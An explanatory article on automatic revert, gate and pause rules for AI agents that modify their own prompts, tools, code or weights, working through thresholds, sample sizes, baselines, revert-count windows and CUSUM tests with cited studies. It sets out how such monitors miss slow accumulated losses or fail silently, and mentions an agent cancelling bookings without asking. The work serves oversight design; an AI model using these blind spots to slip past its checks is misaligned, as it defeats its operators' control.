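# Automatic revert and pause rules for self-modifying systems, compared with human judgment

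## What an automatic breaker does in a system that changes itself

An automatic breaker is a rule that undoes a change an AI system has made to itself, or stops the system from making more, once a measured quantity crosses a limit that people set in advance. It acts without needing anyone's approval at that moment. Such rules have become a practical concern because some AI systems now rewrite parts of themselves while in use, and a person who reviews every change by hand soon becomes the slowest part of the process. Stock exchanges, bank supervisors and nuclear plants have used automatic stops for much longer, and people in those fields also disagree about how much to settle by rule beforehand and how much to leave to human judgment at the time.

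Most of these systems are agents, which are programs built around a large language model that call tools, look things up and carry out tasks over many steps. In *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025) call an agent self-evolving if it modifies its parameters, context, tools or architecture based on its own experience, to do better later. The effect has to last, so an agent that follows a user's request for one conversation and then forgets it has not modified itself. The survey described evolution with no human involvement as still an aspiration, not the norm. The broader term "self-modifying system" covers both these agents and a model that helps to build its own successor.

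### What the systems change

The lightest change a system can make to itself is to text, such as the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before each task. One new sentence there can change how the agent behaves in every task. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (Wang and Qi, 2026) describes a platform that repairs its own agents. In its example, the logs record an airline's agent cancelling bookings without asking the customer. The platform adds "confirm before any cancellation" to the prompt, a second language model approves the edit, and it goes live without a human author. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar loop in LinkedIn's customer support, which breeds and selects new prompts, typically once a week. Some designs change only text, such as the agent in *SePO* (2026), which rewrites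 its own system prompt but not its code, weights or tools.

The platform that Wang and Qi built can also rewrite tool definitions, which are written descriptions of what each tool does and which inputs it takes. The model has no other information about a tool, so a careless description produces wrong calls. The platform can, for instance, add to a refund tool's description that a refund needs a booking number first.

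An agent can also edit the code that runs it. *Exo* (2026) lets an agent do this in the middle of a task and then ask a separate component, the guardian, to activate the new version. By default, the guardian checks only that the new code builds.

The last kind of change is to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *Evo²* (2026) describes the usual method, in which the model generates solutions, feedback from the task picks out the useful ones, and the model trains on those. A person can read an edited prompt in a minute, but not a changed set of weights. The four kinds of change also differ in how cleanly anyone can undo them.

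### Gate, revert, pause and shutdown

Four actions go by overlapping names in this field. They differ in when they act and in what they stop.

A gate acts before a change takes effect. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes one built for agents that write their own behavioural rules. After a failure, the agent drafts a rule, and a program outside the agent's reach replays up to three recorded sessions that went wrong and up to two that went well. The rule becomes permanent only if it raises the relevant score by at least 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, in one of the failed sessions and lowers no measured score by 0.05 or more. Of the 383 rules that the gate rejected on replay evidence, 211 had improved the result on the failure that prompted them but damaged something that previously worked.

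A revert undoes a change that is already live. LinkedIn's system, for example, can return to the previous version of a prompt if its guardrails fail after release. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, distinguishes reverting a change from blocking it before release. A candidate that fails its offline tests never runs. One that passes goes into a "canary", a trial with limited traffic or limited permissions, and if it fails there, the operator must restore the old version. Lonkar supports this scheme with theory and simulation but did not try it on a working agent. A revert also requires the operator to have built a way to restore the old version. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over time, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works.

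The line between a gate and a revert can blur. The rules that Tayebati and colleagues tested could already influence the agent during the trial, because a rule has no effect to measure until it is in force. Rejecting such a rule is therefore partly a revert. Their agents proposed 2,306 rules, and the gate retired 1,062 of them, about 46%. That figure counts rules that were still being tested, so it is not the rate at which settled changes later went wrong and were reverted.

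A pause stops an agent from making further changes to itself, either all changes or a named class such as edits to tools. The agent keeps working during the pause. For example, a support agent continues to answer customers, using the instructions it had when the pause began.

A shutdown stops the agent, so the operator loses the service as well as the improvements. Shutdown alone also doesn't fix the underlying problem. If a bad instruction caused the trouble, it will still be there when the agent restarts, unless somebody has reverted it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a kill switch that suspends a whole class of agents, and treats the authority to use it as a right held by a particular party.

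### One change, or the whole process

The two automatic actions, revert and pause, need separate triggers because they depend on different evidence. The revert trigger is based on a single change. If the agent's earlier performance, the baseline, is *b* and its performance with the change in force is *s*, the rule undoes the change when *b* − *s* reaches a fixed revert threshold, *d*.

The pause trigger monitors the process that produces the changes. It counts reverts over a rolling window, either a recent period or a number of recent changes, and trips when at least *k* of the last *n* changes were reverted.

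A revert removes one bad change but not its cause. If the cause is a broken gate, the next change is likely to be bad too, and a gate can break without anyone noticing. Wang and Qi found such a failure on their own platform, where a language model scored sets of training data for diversity and was supposed to give lopsided ones lower scores. In 9 of 37 configurations, it returned the same score however lopsided the data were, and reported no error. When a gate that screens live changes fails like this, a rise in reverts may be one of the few signs, but only if something other than the broken judge measures the loss.

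Counting reverts catches bursts of failure well but slow decline poorly. In one test by Tayebati and colleagues, the self-modifying agent began 0.017 ahead of an unmodified copy on a task-completion score and ended 0.016 behind, while its active rules grew from 13 to 70. Each rule had passed the gate individually. A further check, which re-tested the accumulated rules on stored cases, did not prevent the decline. A revert count would probably have missed it too, because the damage was spread in small amounts over many tasks.

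### The software circuit breaker

The idea of stopping a system when a count reaches a limit comes from the electrical circuit breaker. Michael Nygard's *Release It!*, a book on keeping software running under real conditions, was new when Toolshed Technologies (2007) recommended it in May 2007. Its section on breakers, which O'Reilly previews as *Pattern 5.2 Circuit Breaker*, starts with house wiring. People plugged too many appliances into one circuit, the heat in the wires rose with the square of the current, and some houses burned down. An electrical breaker cuts the current before the wires get hot enough to start a fire and, unlike a fuse, works again after a reset. Brooker (2022) is not sure that the software version began with Nygard, so it seems safer to say, as Fowler (2014) does in *Circuit Breaker*, that he popularized it.

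In software, a breaker usually protects a call from one program to another over a network. Nygard's slides for *Failure Comes in Flavors* describe faults as clustered: a remote machine that has just failed will probably keep failing for minutes or hours, so an immediate retry is likely to fail too and adds load at the worst time. The breaker therefore sits between the two programs and moves among three states, named after those of an electrical circuit, which carries current when closed.

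While the breaker is closed, it lets calls through and counts the failures. When the count reaches a threshold, the breaker trips open, and every further call returns an error at once without reaching the remote program. After a cooling-off period, the breaker becomes half-open and lets one trial call through. If that call succeeds, the breaker closes again. If it fails, another cooling-off period begins.

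Designs differ in what they count. Fowler's example code trips after five failures and resets the count to zero at every success. He also mentions using a failure rate, such as 50%, or separate limits for different errors, such as 10 timeouts but only 3 connection failures. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern* counts failures within a rolling time window. Current advice for AI agents is similar. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms* recommends "automatic cutoffs" for every outside service that an agent depends on. Its example limits are 50% errors in a 60-second window or 5 timeouts in a row, and the system attempts recovery every 30 seconds.

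The AWS cutoffs protect an agent from failing services but not from its own edits. The three states carry over to self-modification. Closed means changes take effect, open means they are paused, and half-open would allow one trial change under observation. But unlike a failed call, a bad change stays in force until something removes it, so the breaker has to undo changes as well as stop them. Bad changes are also harder to detect. A failed call is obvious within seconds, but a bad change may show only as a dip in the score from a verifier, the program, model or person that judges whether the changed system works well.

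The failure count also needs adapting. If every success resets it to zero, an agent that gets every second change wrong never trips the breaker. Counting failures over the last *n* changes avoids this problem.

Brooker's more general objection is that modern distributed systems can partly fail and still serve some users, but a breaker turns that partial failure into a complete one. Similarly, a run of bad tool edits could trigger a pause that also stops harmless prompt edits, which is a reason to let a pause cover only a named class of changes.

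(In AI safety research, "circuit breakers" is also the name of an unrelated method that acts on a model's internal representations.)

### Mechanical and discretionary

A rule is mechanical if both its trigger and its response are fixed in advance. Discretion is the authority to decide at the time whether to revert, pause or restart. Most real arrangements combine the two, and it is easier to classify them by asking who sets the trigger, who decides that it has been met, and who restarts the system.

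| Arrangement | Who sets the trigger | Who decides that it has been met | Who restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaker in a house | The manufacturer, through the rating | The device | Usually a person at the switch |
| Self-resetting software breaker (Fowler) | The programmer | The program, though staff can also trip it | The program, by a trial call, or staff |
| Cutoff for an agent's outside services (AWS) | The operating team, for each service | The program | The program, by a recovery probe |
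| Canary trial of a self-made change (Lonkar) | The operator, before deployment | The monitoring, or whoever holds the authority to stop | No restart: an altered version enters as a new candidate |

People set the trigger in every row, so a mechanical rule still relies on human judgment. People make that judgment earlier, when nobody is under pressure but nobody has seen the case either. Much of the disagreement over automatic breakers is about whether that is a good trade.

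With AI systems, the second question is often not the most mechanical of the three, although it looks that way. A breaker may apply a fixed limit to a score that is uncertain because it comes from a language model's judgment. Wang and Qi graded the same 80 airline conversations with a language model and with a program that checks the database. The two agreed at 0.70, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what a judge would get by always giving the same answer.

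A single system can also have different rules for different kinds of change. On the platform that Wang and Qi describe, edits to prompts, tools and skills (stored procedures that the agent can reuse) may go live without human oversight, but an update to the weights needs a person's approval. Lonkar proposes sorting changes into risk tiers before testing them. The tier would determine how much approval a change needs and who may roll it back.

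### A running example

Suppose an airline's support agent makes 40 changes a day to its own instructions and tools. When the agent is working normally, 5% of these changes, or two a day, end in a revert. The agent is paused when 4 of the last 20 changes have ended in a revert. These figures are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic and don't come from a deployed system. Forty changes a day is much faster than LinkedIn's weekly cycle but not absurd, given that Tayebati and colleagues' agents proposed about 144 rules per test run.

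This agent makes twenty changes in half a day, and ordinarily one of them fails. Suppose the airline changes its refund policy overnight, but the agent's reference documents have not yet been updated. The agent starts writing instructions based on the old policy. The third change of the morning lowers the share of cases the agent solves by more than the revert threshold, so the system undoes the change. The same happens to the seventh, twelfth and fifteenth. None of these reverts would be alarming on its own, but the fourth trips the breaker. The agent keeps answering customers with the instructions that were not reverted, but its next edit does not take effect.

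Engineers chose the numbers 4 and 20 long before that morning, and a program did the counting. A timer, a test, or a person who notices the stale documents could end the pause, but the example doesn't specify which. Sometimes the four reverts will be only bad luck, and then the choice matters in a different way.

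## How large a loss should undo a change

The revert rule undoes a change once the score has fallen by the threshold, *d*. Before the rule can run, an operator has to choose the metric that produces the score, the earlier performance to use as a baseline, the value of *d*, and the number of tasks to score before comparing. These choices depend on each other. In particular, the operator can't sensibly choose *d* without knowing how much the score varies when nothing has changed.

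### How often an unchanged agent fails the test

Suppose the airline's agent solves 80% of its tasks, and the operator scores 100 tasks before a change and 100 different ones after it. Suppose also that the change has no effect at all. The two scores will still differ, because some batches of tasks are harder than others and because a language model doesn't always answer the same question the same way. If tasks succeed or fail independently, the standard deviation of the difference, which is the typical size of a chance swing, is

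√(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 100) ≈ 0.057, or 5.7 points.

A threshold of 5 points is less than one standard deviation. By the normal approximation, the unchanged agent's score falls by at least that much about 19% of the time, causing the rule to undo a harmless change. (The figure is nearer 21% if a fall of exactly 5 points counts and 17% if it doesn't.) With 1,000 tasks before and 1,000 after, the standard deviation shrinks to 1.8 points and the false revert rate falls to about 0.3%.

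At 40 changes a day, a 19% false revert rate means seven or eight false reverts daily. That averages 3.8 in every 20 changes, and four reverts are enough to pause the agent. The running example's ordinary revert rate of 5% therefore requires a less noisy measurement than 100 tasks can give.

Larger samples also help the rule to catch real damage:

| True loss caused by the change | Chance of a revert, 100 tasks before and after | Chance of a revert, 1,000 tasks before and after |
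|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 0.3% |
| 2 points | 30% | 5% |
| 5 points | 50% | 50% |
| 10 points | 79% | 99.5% |

The third row is the same in both columns because the measured loss is as likely to be above the true loss as below it. A change with a true loss of more than 5 points can therefore survive a 5-point threshold. With 100 tasks, a change with a true loss of 10 points stays in force about one time in five.

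The number of tasks needed on each side is roughly

*n* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)(*z*/*d*)²,

where *p* is the share of tasks that the agent solves and *z* depends on how many false reverts the operator will accept (2.33 for 1%). For a 5-point threshold this comes to about 690 tasks. Because the threshold is squared, halving it to 2.5 points takes four times as many, and a 1-point threshold takes about 17,300.

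Few operators can score 690 live conversations for every change. Forty changes a day would require 27,600 conversations, even if the sample taken after one change also serves as the baseline for the next. The changes would also have to go live one at a time, because if two go live together, either could have caused a fall in the score. An airline with less traffic has to limit its agent to fewer changes, tolerate larger losses, or test on stored conversations.

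Two other methods reduce the noise with fewer resources. The first is to use the same tasks before and after the change. If an agent's results on the same task have a correlation of 0.5, the rate of false reverts falls from 19% to about 11%. Lonkar builds his scheme on such paired comparisons, but notes that they may not be feasible when a change alters which tasks the agent can take on or which tools it has. The second is to undo a change only if another, fresh pair of samples also shows a 5-point loss. That cuts false reverts to about 3.5%, but lowers the chance of catching a true 10-point loss from 79% to 63%.

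### A revert rule on simulated robots

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, tried a revert rule on a pair of simulated robot arms learning to fit a peg into a hole. The neural networks that control the arms trained for 13 rounds, and each round produced a new version. The rule put every new version into service, then restored the previous one if the reward fell more than 15% below the median of the last three rounds. In rounds 5, 8 and 11, the researchers replaced the new version with one they had damaged by adding random noise to the networks' weights. They did the whole run four times with different random seeds, which gave 12 damaged versions.

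The rule caught nine of the 12 damaged versions and never tripped on an undamaged one. All three misses came from one of the four runs, where the reward fell by 9.5%, 6.0% and 13.4%, each within the tolerated 15%. The rule caught all three damaged versions in each of the other runs, so someone operating just one of these robots would have seen it catch every fault or none. Qin and colleagues therefore treat the 12 faults as four observations rather than 12 independent ones.

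To find out why, they damaged the final version from each run by varying amounts, three times at each level, and ran each damaged version on the task 30 times.

| Noise added, relative to the spread of the weights | Average fall in reward (lowest to highest run) | Trips out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −10.3% to −0.5% (a gain) | 0 |
| 0.05 | −7.7% to 0.9% | 0 |
| 0.1 | −3.0% to 4.2% | 0 |
| 0.15 | 1.7% to 7.1% | 0 |
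| 0.2 | 1.1% to 12.7% | 0 |
| 0.35 | 10.9% to 21.7% | 5 |
| 0.5 | 17.7% to 27.5% | 11 |

The rule ignored damage up to 0.2, as intended, because the resulting loss was below 15%. An operator who chooses a 15% threshold accepts all such losses. The heaviest damage, 0.5, which was also the amount used in the original test, caused an average loss of only about 18% in two of the four runs, so an unlucky measurement could easily fall below 15%. In one of those two runs, the rule had missed everything. A single catch rate is therefore not very informative, because the rate depends on how far the losses from typical faults in a particular system exceed the threshold.

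There were no false trips, which is encouraging, but there were few trials. In the second test, none of the 12 trials without damage caused a false trip, but a rule that trips falsely in 20% of such trials would produce the same result about 7% of the time.

The reverts also may not have helped much here. A damaged version had to be in use for a round before the rule could act, and the reward in that round fell by 17.6% on average, compared with 14.5% without protection. In both cases performance took about 0.9 rounds on average to recover, because ordinary training usually repaired the damage by the next round. The recovery average without protection excludes one of the 12 falls, which did not recover in the time allowed. Reverts would probably matter more for something like an edited prompt, which doesn't repair itself.

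The researchers also tested a gate in place of the revert rule. It ran the new version and the current one for 30 fresh attempts each and let the new one into service only if its average reward was within 10% of the current version's. The gate stopped all 12 damaged versions, and the reward in service did not fall systematically. But Qin and colleagues had chosen damage that would lower reward by well over 10%, so this result was, as they say, close to guaranteed.

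The gate rejected an average of 22.5% of the undamaged versions, with rates of 0, 0, 40 and 50% in the four runs. Some of those rejections may have been right, since ordinary training can also make a robot worse, but the researchers had no independent way to tell. The gate was also stricter than the revert rule (10% against 15%), so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of testing before release. Still, the gate requires 60 extra attempts a round and blocks some good changes, while the revert rule allows a round of poor service whenever a fault gets through. Qin and colleagues recommend using both, with the gate in front of the revert rule.

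### Which scores to compare

Qin and colleagues measured reward, which gives credit for partial progress, rather than whether the peg ended up in the hole. Success was so rare that its rate could be zero both before and after the damage, in which case no threshold could detect a loss. A metric has to start high enough for a loss to show, and it has to cover the work the system is meant to do. In the same study, a safety shield judged only by the violations it prevented scored almost perfectly because it stopped the robot from moving.

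Even a good metric can hide damage when used alone. For example, a change that fixes six tasks and breaks five others raises the average score. The gate that Tayebati and colleagues built for self-written rules is designed to catch such changes by checking every metric in every replayed session. A gain of 0.05 in one session counts as an improvement, but a single loss of that size fails the rule, however many gains it makes. Of the rules that failed on replay, 172 had not improved the failure they were written to fix. The other 211, mentioned earlier, fixed that failure but made something else worse, so an operator who checked only the original failure would have kept them. In one of those cases, the task-completion score fell by 0.60.

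The 211 cases are good evidence that self-written fixes often do damage, but they are not a reliable estimate of how often. The test compares four metrics across five sessions, so there are 20 chances for a score to drop. If each score had a 2% chance of dropping by 0.05 through luck, independently of the others, a harmless rule would fail about a third of the time. Tayebati and colleagues did not measure how often a repeated replay gives the same outcome, or how the results depend on the 0.05 margins, and they acknowledge that scores near the margin may reflect chance. The gate could also easily miss harm elsewhere, because it replayed at most two sessions that had gone well and did not pick them for their relevance to the new rule.

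In the same study, the gate could not test for side effects on one benchmark, Terminal-Bench, because replaying sessions would have meant rebuilding and rerunning the whole task environment. Instead, it checked whether the original failure became rarer over the next three sessions. If there was no earlier history to compare with, a rule could pass even if the failure came back in two of the three. The gate rejected none of the 70 rules the agents proposed on this benchmark.

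A different approach is to count broken cases. *Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) describes a Fastino Labs system that retrains small language models on their own mistakes. The system returns to the previous training data and settings after any fall in the score. When it is improving a model already in service, it also allows at most two errors on cases the model used to get right. The limit is a count because a percentage would permit more broken cases as the test set grew. In one run, the score of a model that sorts customers' requests by intent fell from 99.3% to 98.5% after retraining, and the system went back to the earlier version.

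In the airline example, with 100 tasks before and after, a zero threshold would undo nearly half of all harmless changes. Mistaken rollbacks do less harm in the Pioneer Agent than at the airline, because it tests retrained models before they go into service. They waste computing time but don't disturb customers, so its rollback works more like a gate. As Atreja and colleagues note, the deployed model's score on the company's own test can never fall, because the system discards any version that scores worse. A rising score under that rule is not evidence that the discarded versions were really worse.

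### Which earlier performance to use as the baseline

The choice of baseline can decide whether a rule trips. In the robot run where the revert rule caught nothing, the third fall was 13.4% against the median of the last three rounds, which is within the tolerance. Against a three-round mean, it was 19.2%, which would have tripped the rule. A single unusually good round raises the mean but may not change the median. Neither baseline is correct in general. Using the median avoids some false trips after lucky rounds, but here it also caused the rule to miss a version that the researchers had deliberately damaged.

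A baseline taken from recent rounds can also lag behind an improving system. In the robot tests without damage, one run's final version scored an average of 10.3% above its baseline. That version would have to lose about 23% of its current performance before it triggered a rule with a 15% tolerance.

Tayebati and colleagues avoid the lag by using the best score so far. Their system scores the agent after every turn of a task and keeps a running peak for each progress metric. A score counts as a gain if it beats the peak by at least 0.02, and *z* is the number of scores since the last gain. The system raises an alarm in either of two cases:

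- stall: *z* ≥ 10 and peak < 0.5
- drop: current score < peak − 0.15

The stall condition catches an agent that stops making progress before reaching 0.5. It isn't triggered by an agent that levels off after reaching 0.5, or by one that starts low but keeps improving. These formulas determine when the agent should try to repair itself, not when to undo a change, but the drop formula has the same form as a revert rule, with a threshold of 0.15 and the peak as its baseline.

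An agent's peak score partly reflects luck. If its true score stays at 0.70, with chance swings of 0.10 from one turn to the next, its best score after ten turns will be around 0.85. The alarm level is then about 0.70, which is the agent's ordinary performance, so about half of its later turns would raise an alarm although nothing has gone wrong. The peak also climbs as the system scores more turns.

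Tayebati and colleagues require a second sign of trouble after such an alarm. When performance stalls or drops, the system checks more specific scores, such as whether the agent called the right tool with the right inputs. It stores the session as evidence for testing new rules only if one of these scores is also below its limit. This check confirmed between 29% and 83% of alarms, depending on the run. The spread suggests that a peak-based alarm alone would be a poor reason to undo a change, though the unconfirmed alarms weren't necessarily false.

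### Small losses that add up

The most natural baseline for judging a change is the version just before it, because the comparison isolates that change's effect. But this baseline drops whenever the agent gets worse, so small losses can accumulate. Suppose a rule allows each change to lower performance by up to 2% relative to the previous version. After 20 changes that each use the full allowance, the agent retains 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67 of its original performance, a 33% loss that never triggers a revert. The airline's agent, which makes 20 changes in half a day, could go from solving 80% of its tasks in the morning to 53% by the evening, with no single change lowering the rate by more than 1.6 percentage points.

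This is a worst case, because real changes include some improvements. But an agent that constantly makes changes, and keeps nearly all those whose harm is too small to measure, has no protection against it. A stricter threshold doesn't solve the problem, because a 1-point threshold would take about 17,300 tasks before every change and as many after it. The Pioneer Agent runs a second check on the preceding version's test set, but this covers only one version back.

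Lonkar's remedy is to keep one earlier version as a fixed reference. If the airline compared each new version with that morning's version, the rule would trip at the fourth change, when the accumulated loss passed 5 points, instead of never tripping (leaving noise aside). But a trip would no longer mean that the latest change was especially harmful. The fourth change did no more harm than any of the three before it, and undoing it alone would leave the agent 4.7 points down, close enough to the limit for the next small loss to trip the rule again.

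A fixed reference also becomes lenient once the agent has improved. If the agent rises from 80% to 90%, a rule that allows 5 points below the old reference would let it fall to 75%, a loss of 15 points. Lonkar therefore makes two comparisons. A change must improve on the current version by a set amount in at least one thing it is meant to improve. It must also stay within a margin, ε, below the fixed reference on each of a list of protected abilities. This second comparison is still lenient, but its purpose is only to keep the agent above a floor.

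The second comparison is a non-inferiority test, which rejects a change unless the data rule out a loss greater than ε, whereas an ordinary revert rule keeps the change unless the measured loss is large enough. With 100 tasks on each side and no measured difference, a one-sided 95% confidence bound still allows for a true loss of 9.3 points. If ε is 5 points, the change fails the test, even though a revert rule with a 5-point threshold would have kept it. With 1,000 tasks on each side, the bound is 2.9 points and the change passes. Lonkar classes results like the 100-task one as inconclusive and keeps the existing version, but wants them labelled differently from real failures in the logs.

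No reference can last forever, because the work changes and an old version may stop being a sensible standard. If the operator simply adopts a newer one, the drift can begin again from there. Lonkar requires a separate "bridge" test for each replacement, in which the proposed reference must be no worse than the old one by more than a further margin, ρ. The losses can then add up only through those margins. After *K* replacements, the current version's performance on a protected ability is below that of the original reference by at most

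ε + ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρ*ₖ*.

With ε at 5 points and three replacements at 1 point each, the total loss cannot exceed 8 points, however many changes the agent makes. If the operator sets the overall error rate at 5%, this bound holds with at least 95% probability across all tests in the sequence. The bound requires the same metric and the same mix of tasks throughout. If the airline's customers begin to ask about different things, the margins from before and after can't simply be added. The bound also doesn't protect abilities that nobody listed.

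The guarantee requires a lot of data. Lonkar calculates that for a change whose true effect clears the required margin by 10 points, a test needs 84,564 observations to be reasonably sure of passing it, and the hundredth test in the sequence needs 231,929. The airline's agent would reach its hundredth test on its third day. Later tests need more observations because the total allowed error rate is spread over an unlimited series of tests, so each later test gets a smaller share. About 80% of the observations are used to check the everyday scorer against a more trustworthy one. In Lonkar's simulation, with 5,000 observations of each kind and an unbiased scorer, the test accepted only 52.6% of changes that truly improved the main score by 25 points. He suggests that fixing a limit on the number of changes in advance, or using more efficient statistical bounds, could reduce the number of observations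 needed.

An operator who can't run the full scheme can still use its main idea. The airline could compare each new version with the one before it, using a generous threshold that catches only serious damage. Once a night, it could also compare the current version with a fixed reference on 1,000 stored conversations that the agent has not learned from. With a 5-point threshold and fresh conversations for both versions, an unchanged agent would fail the nightly comparison about once a year, while a true loss of 10 points would almost always show. The comparison would not identify which of the day's 40 changes did the harm.

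## How long a window to count over

The pause rule counts reverts, but even a healthy agent produces some. The length of the window determines how often bad luck looks like a fault, and how long a real fault can continue before it shows up in the count.

### Hours or changes

A window measured in hours works badly when changes are rare. The airline's agent makes fewer than two an hour on average. A rule that paused it whenever 20% of the last hour's changes were reverted would trip on nearly every revert, because one revert in two changes is 50%. Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a chapter of the *Site Reliability Workbook*, describes the same problem for quiet web services. If a service gets 10 requests an hour and is allowed to fail one in a thousand, a single failed request uses up 13.9% of the failures allowed for the month.

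A time window therefore needs a minimum count, below which the rule doesn't act, so the breaker may be unable to act for hours on a quiet night. Counting over the last 20 changes avoids this problem, but the window can reach back several days when the agent slows down, and last week's reverts are weak evidence about today.

The choice between counting over time and counting over changes also matters after the breaker trips. Old reverts drop out of a time window as time passes, even during a pause. But the agent makes no changes while paused, so its last 20 changes still include the four that ended in reverts. Unless the operator clears the count when resetting the breaker, it may trip again at the next change.

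### Four reverts in twenty changes

If each change independently has a 5% chance of ending in a revert, the number of reverts in 20 changes follows a binomial distribution. The chance of four or more is

1 − Σ C(20, *i*) × 0.05^*i* × 0.95^(20 − *i*), summed over *i* = 0, 1, 2, 3,

which comes to 1.6%. If a fault raises the revert rate to 20%, the chance is 59%.

The airline's agent makes 1,200 changes in a 30-day month. If the breaker checked them in 60 separate blocks of 20, it would trip falsely about once a month (60 × 1.6%). A rolling window moves forward with every change, so it also catches clusters that straddle two blocks. For example, reverts at changes 15, 18, 23 and 26 span only 12 changes, so they fit in one rolling window even though each block contains just two of them. Neighbouring windows share 19 of their 20 changes, so the 1,200 checks are far from independent. If the count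 restarts after each trip, an exact calculation gives one false trip about every 480 changes, or 2.5 a month.

The 480 is the rule's average run length, the average number of changes before it trips when nothing is wrong. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) describes the central problem of the field as the trade-off between run length and detection delay, the time between the start of a fault and the alarm. The table shows this trade-off for three rules that all trip at 20% reverts.

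| Rule | Average changes between false trips | False trips a month | Average delay once the revert rate is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of the last 10 | 74 | 16 | 11 changes (6.5 hours) |
| 4 of the last 20 | 480 | 2.5 | 23 changes (14 hours) |
| 8 of the last 40 | 11,000 | 0.1 | 47 changes (28 hours) |

The delays assume no reverts in the window when the fault begins. The shortest window is prone to false trips because two unlucky changes close together are enough to trip it. The longest is slow because eight reverts must happen first, which takes 40 changes on average at a 20% revert rate. Each doubling of the window roughly doubles the delay, but the first doubling makes false trips 6 times rarer and the second makes them more than 20 times rarer.

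### Adding up the evidence

A window gives every revert inside it the same weight and excludes everything outside it. The cumulative-sum test (CUSUM), which E. S. Page introduced in a 1954 paper, has no fixed window. It measures how much more likely each outcome would be with the fault than without it.

In the airline example, a revert is four times as likely at a 20% revert rate as at 5%, and a surviving change is 0.80/0.95 ≈ 0.84 times as likely. Multiplying these ratios over a run of changes gives how many times as likely that run is with the fault as without it. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each revert adds ln 4 ≈ 1.39 and each surviving change subtracts about 0.17.

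Nobody knows when a fault began, so the test uses whichever starting point makes the evidence strongest. This is equivalent to keeping a running sum that never falls below zero:

*W* after a change = max(0, *W* before it + the change's score).

The breaker trips when *W* reaches a limit, *b*. Without the floor at zero, a long good record would push *W* far below zero, and the breaker would then take longer to trip after a new fault.

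Suppose the limit is ln 1,000 ≈ 6.91. Each time the sum returns to zero, a new attempt to reach the limit begins. In a healthy agent, the likelihood ratio has an average value of 1, so its chance of ever reaching 1,000 in one attempt is at most 1 in 1,000. Each attempt uses at least one change, so false trips come at least 1,000 changes apart on average. During the fault, the sum rises by an average of

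0.2 × 1.39 − 0.8 × 0.17 ≈ 0.14

per change, and 6.91/0.14 gives a delay of roughly 49 changes.

The guarantee of 1,000 changes between false trips is very conservative here. A direct calculation puts false trips about 18,000 changes, or 15 months, apart, with a delay of 47 changes. On the morning described earlier, when reverts at changes 3, 7, 12 and 15 tripped the 4-of-20 rule, the sum would have reached only 4.0. Three more reverts in quick succession would have been needed to trip this test.

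For the same fault, though, CUSUM is only slightly better than a well-chosen window. With its limit lowered to 3.4, it trips falsely about once every 500 changes and has a delay of 22 changes, compared with 480 and 23 for the 4-of-20 rule. Its advantage is clearer when a fault is worse than expected. If every change starts to fail, CUSUM with a limit of ln 1,000 trips after five changes. The 8-of-40 rule, which has the same delay for the original fault, trips after eight.

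The breaker is slow to detect mild faults. The sum rises on average only if the revert rate is above 11%. If the rate doubles from 5% to 10%, the sum still tends to fall, and the breaker takes about 350 changes, or nearly nine days, to trip. An operator who cares about a rise to 10% has to set the scores for that rate.

In *Many Steps into One*, Zhou, Rong and colleagues (2026) show that any counter with a floor is a CUSUM for some particular change, even if its designer never chose one. They studied agents that store shortcuts to answers and drop a shortcut when it fails too often. For a shortcut that normally fails 5% of the time, adding 1 for a failure and subtracting 1 for a success is the right test only for a jump to 95%. If failures rise to 25%, adding 7 for a failure and subtracting 1 for a success detects the change after 41 uses, with false alarms about 160,000 uses apart. Equal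 weighting takes 5.7 times as long.

Zhou and colleagues tested counters without a floor by editing the facts behind stored shortcuts. The counters, modelled on two published agent systems, ExpeL and ACE, left about half of 156 outdated shortcuts in use at the end, while a likelihood-ratio rule left 2%.

### In what sense CUSUM is the best test

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, gave the standard way to compare such tests. Among rules whose false trips are at least a chosen distance apart on average, the best is the one with the shortest average delay when the fault starts at the worst possible moment, after the least helpful run of earlier results. Lorden proved that the ratio of CUSUM's delay to the best possible delay tends to 1 as false trips become rarer. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, proved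 that CUSUM achieves the best possible delay exactly, not only in the limit.

Both results assume that the observations are independent, that they follow one known distribution before the fault and another known distribution after it, and that the change is permanent. The airline's operator can estimate the 5% from past logs but has to guess the 20%, because the fault hasn't happened yet. Ritov (1990), in *Decision Theoretic Optimality of the Cusum Procedure*, gave another proof of the exact result under the same assumptions.

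### Pairing a long window with a short one

Google's workbook solves the related problem of when to alert engineers that a service is failing too many requests. A service that promises 99.9% success over 30 days has an "error budget" of 0.1%. Its burn rate is the current error rate divided by the error budget, so a burn rate of 1 uses up the budget in exactly 30 days. An alert fires only if the burn rate exceeds the alert's threshold in both a long window and a short one.

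| Long window | Short window | Burn rate | Budget used in the long window | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 5 minutes | 14.4 | 2% | Page an engineer |
| 6 hours | 30 minutes | 6 | 5% | Page an engineer |
| 24 hours | 2 hours | 3 | 10% | Open a ticket |
| 3 days | 6 hours | 1 | 10% | Open a ticket |

The long window shows whether there have been enough errors to matter, and the short one shows whether they are continuing. In Google's example, a service has 15% errors for 10 minutes. The alert starts after five minutes and stops five minutes after the errors end. With the one-hour window alone, it would continue for an hour. Using different burn rates also lets the alerts catch both sudden and slow failures. With a single threshold of 36 times the allowed rate over one hour, a service could burn at 35 times that rate and use up its monthly error budget in 20.5 hours without an alert.

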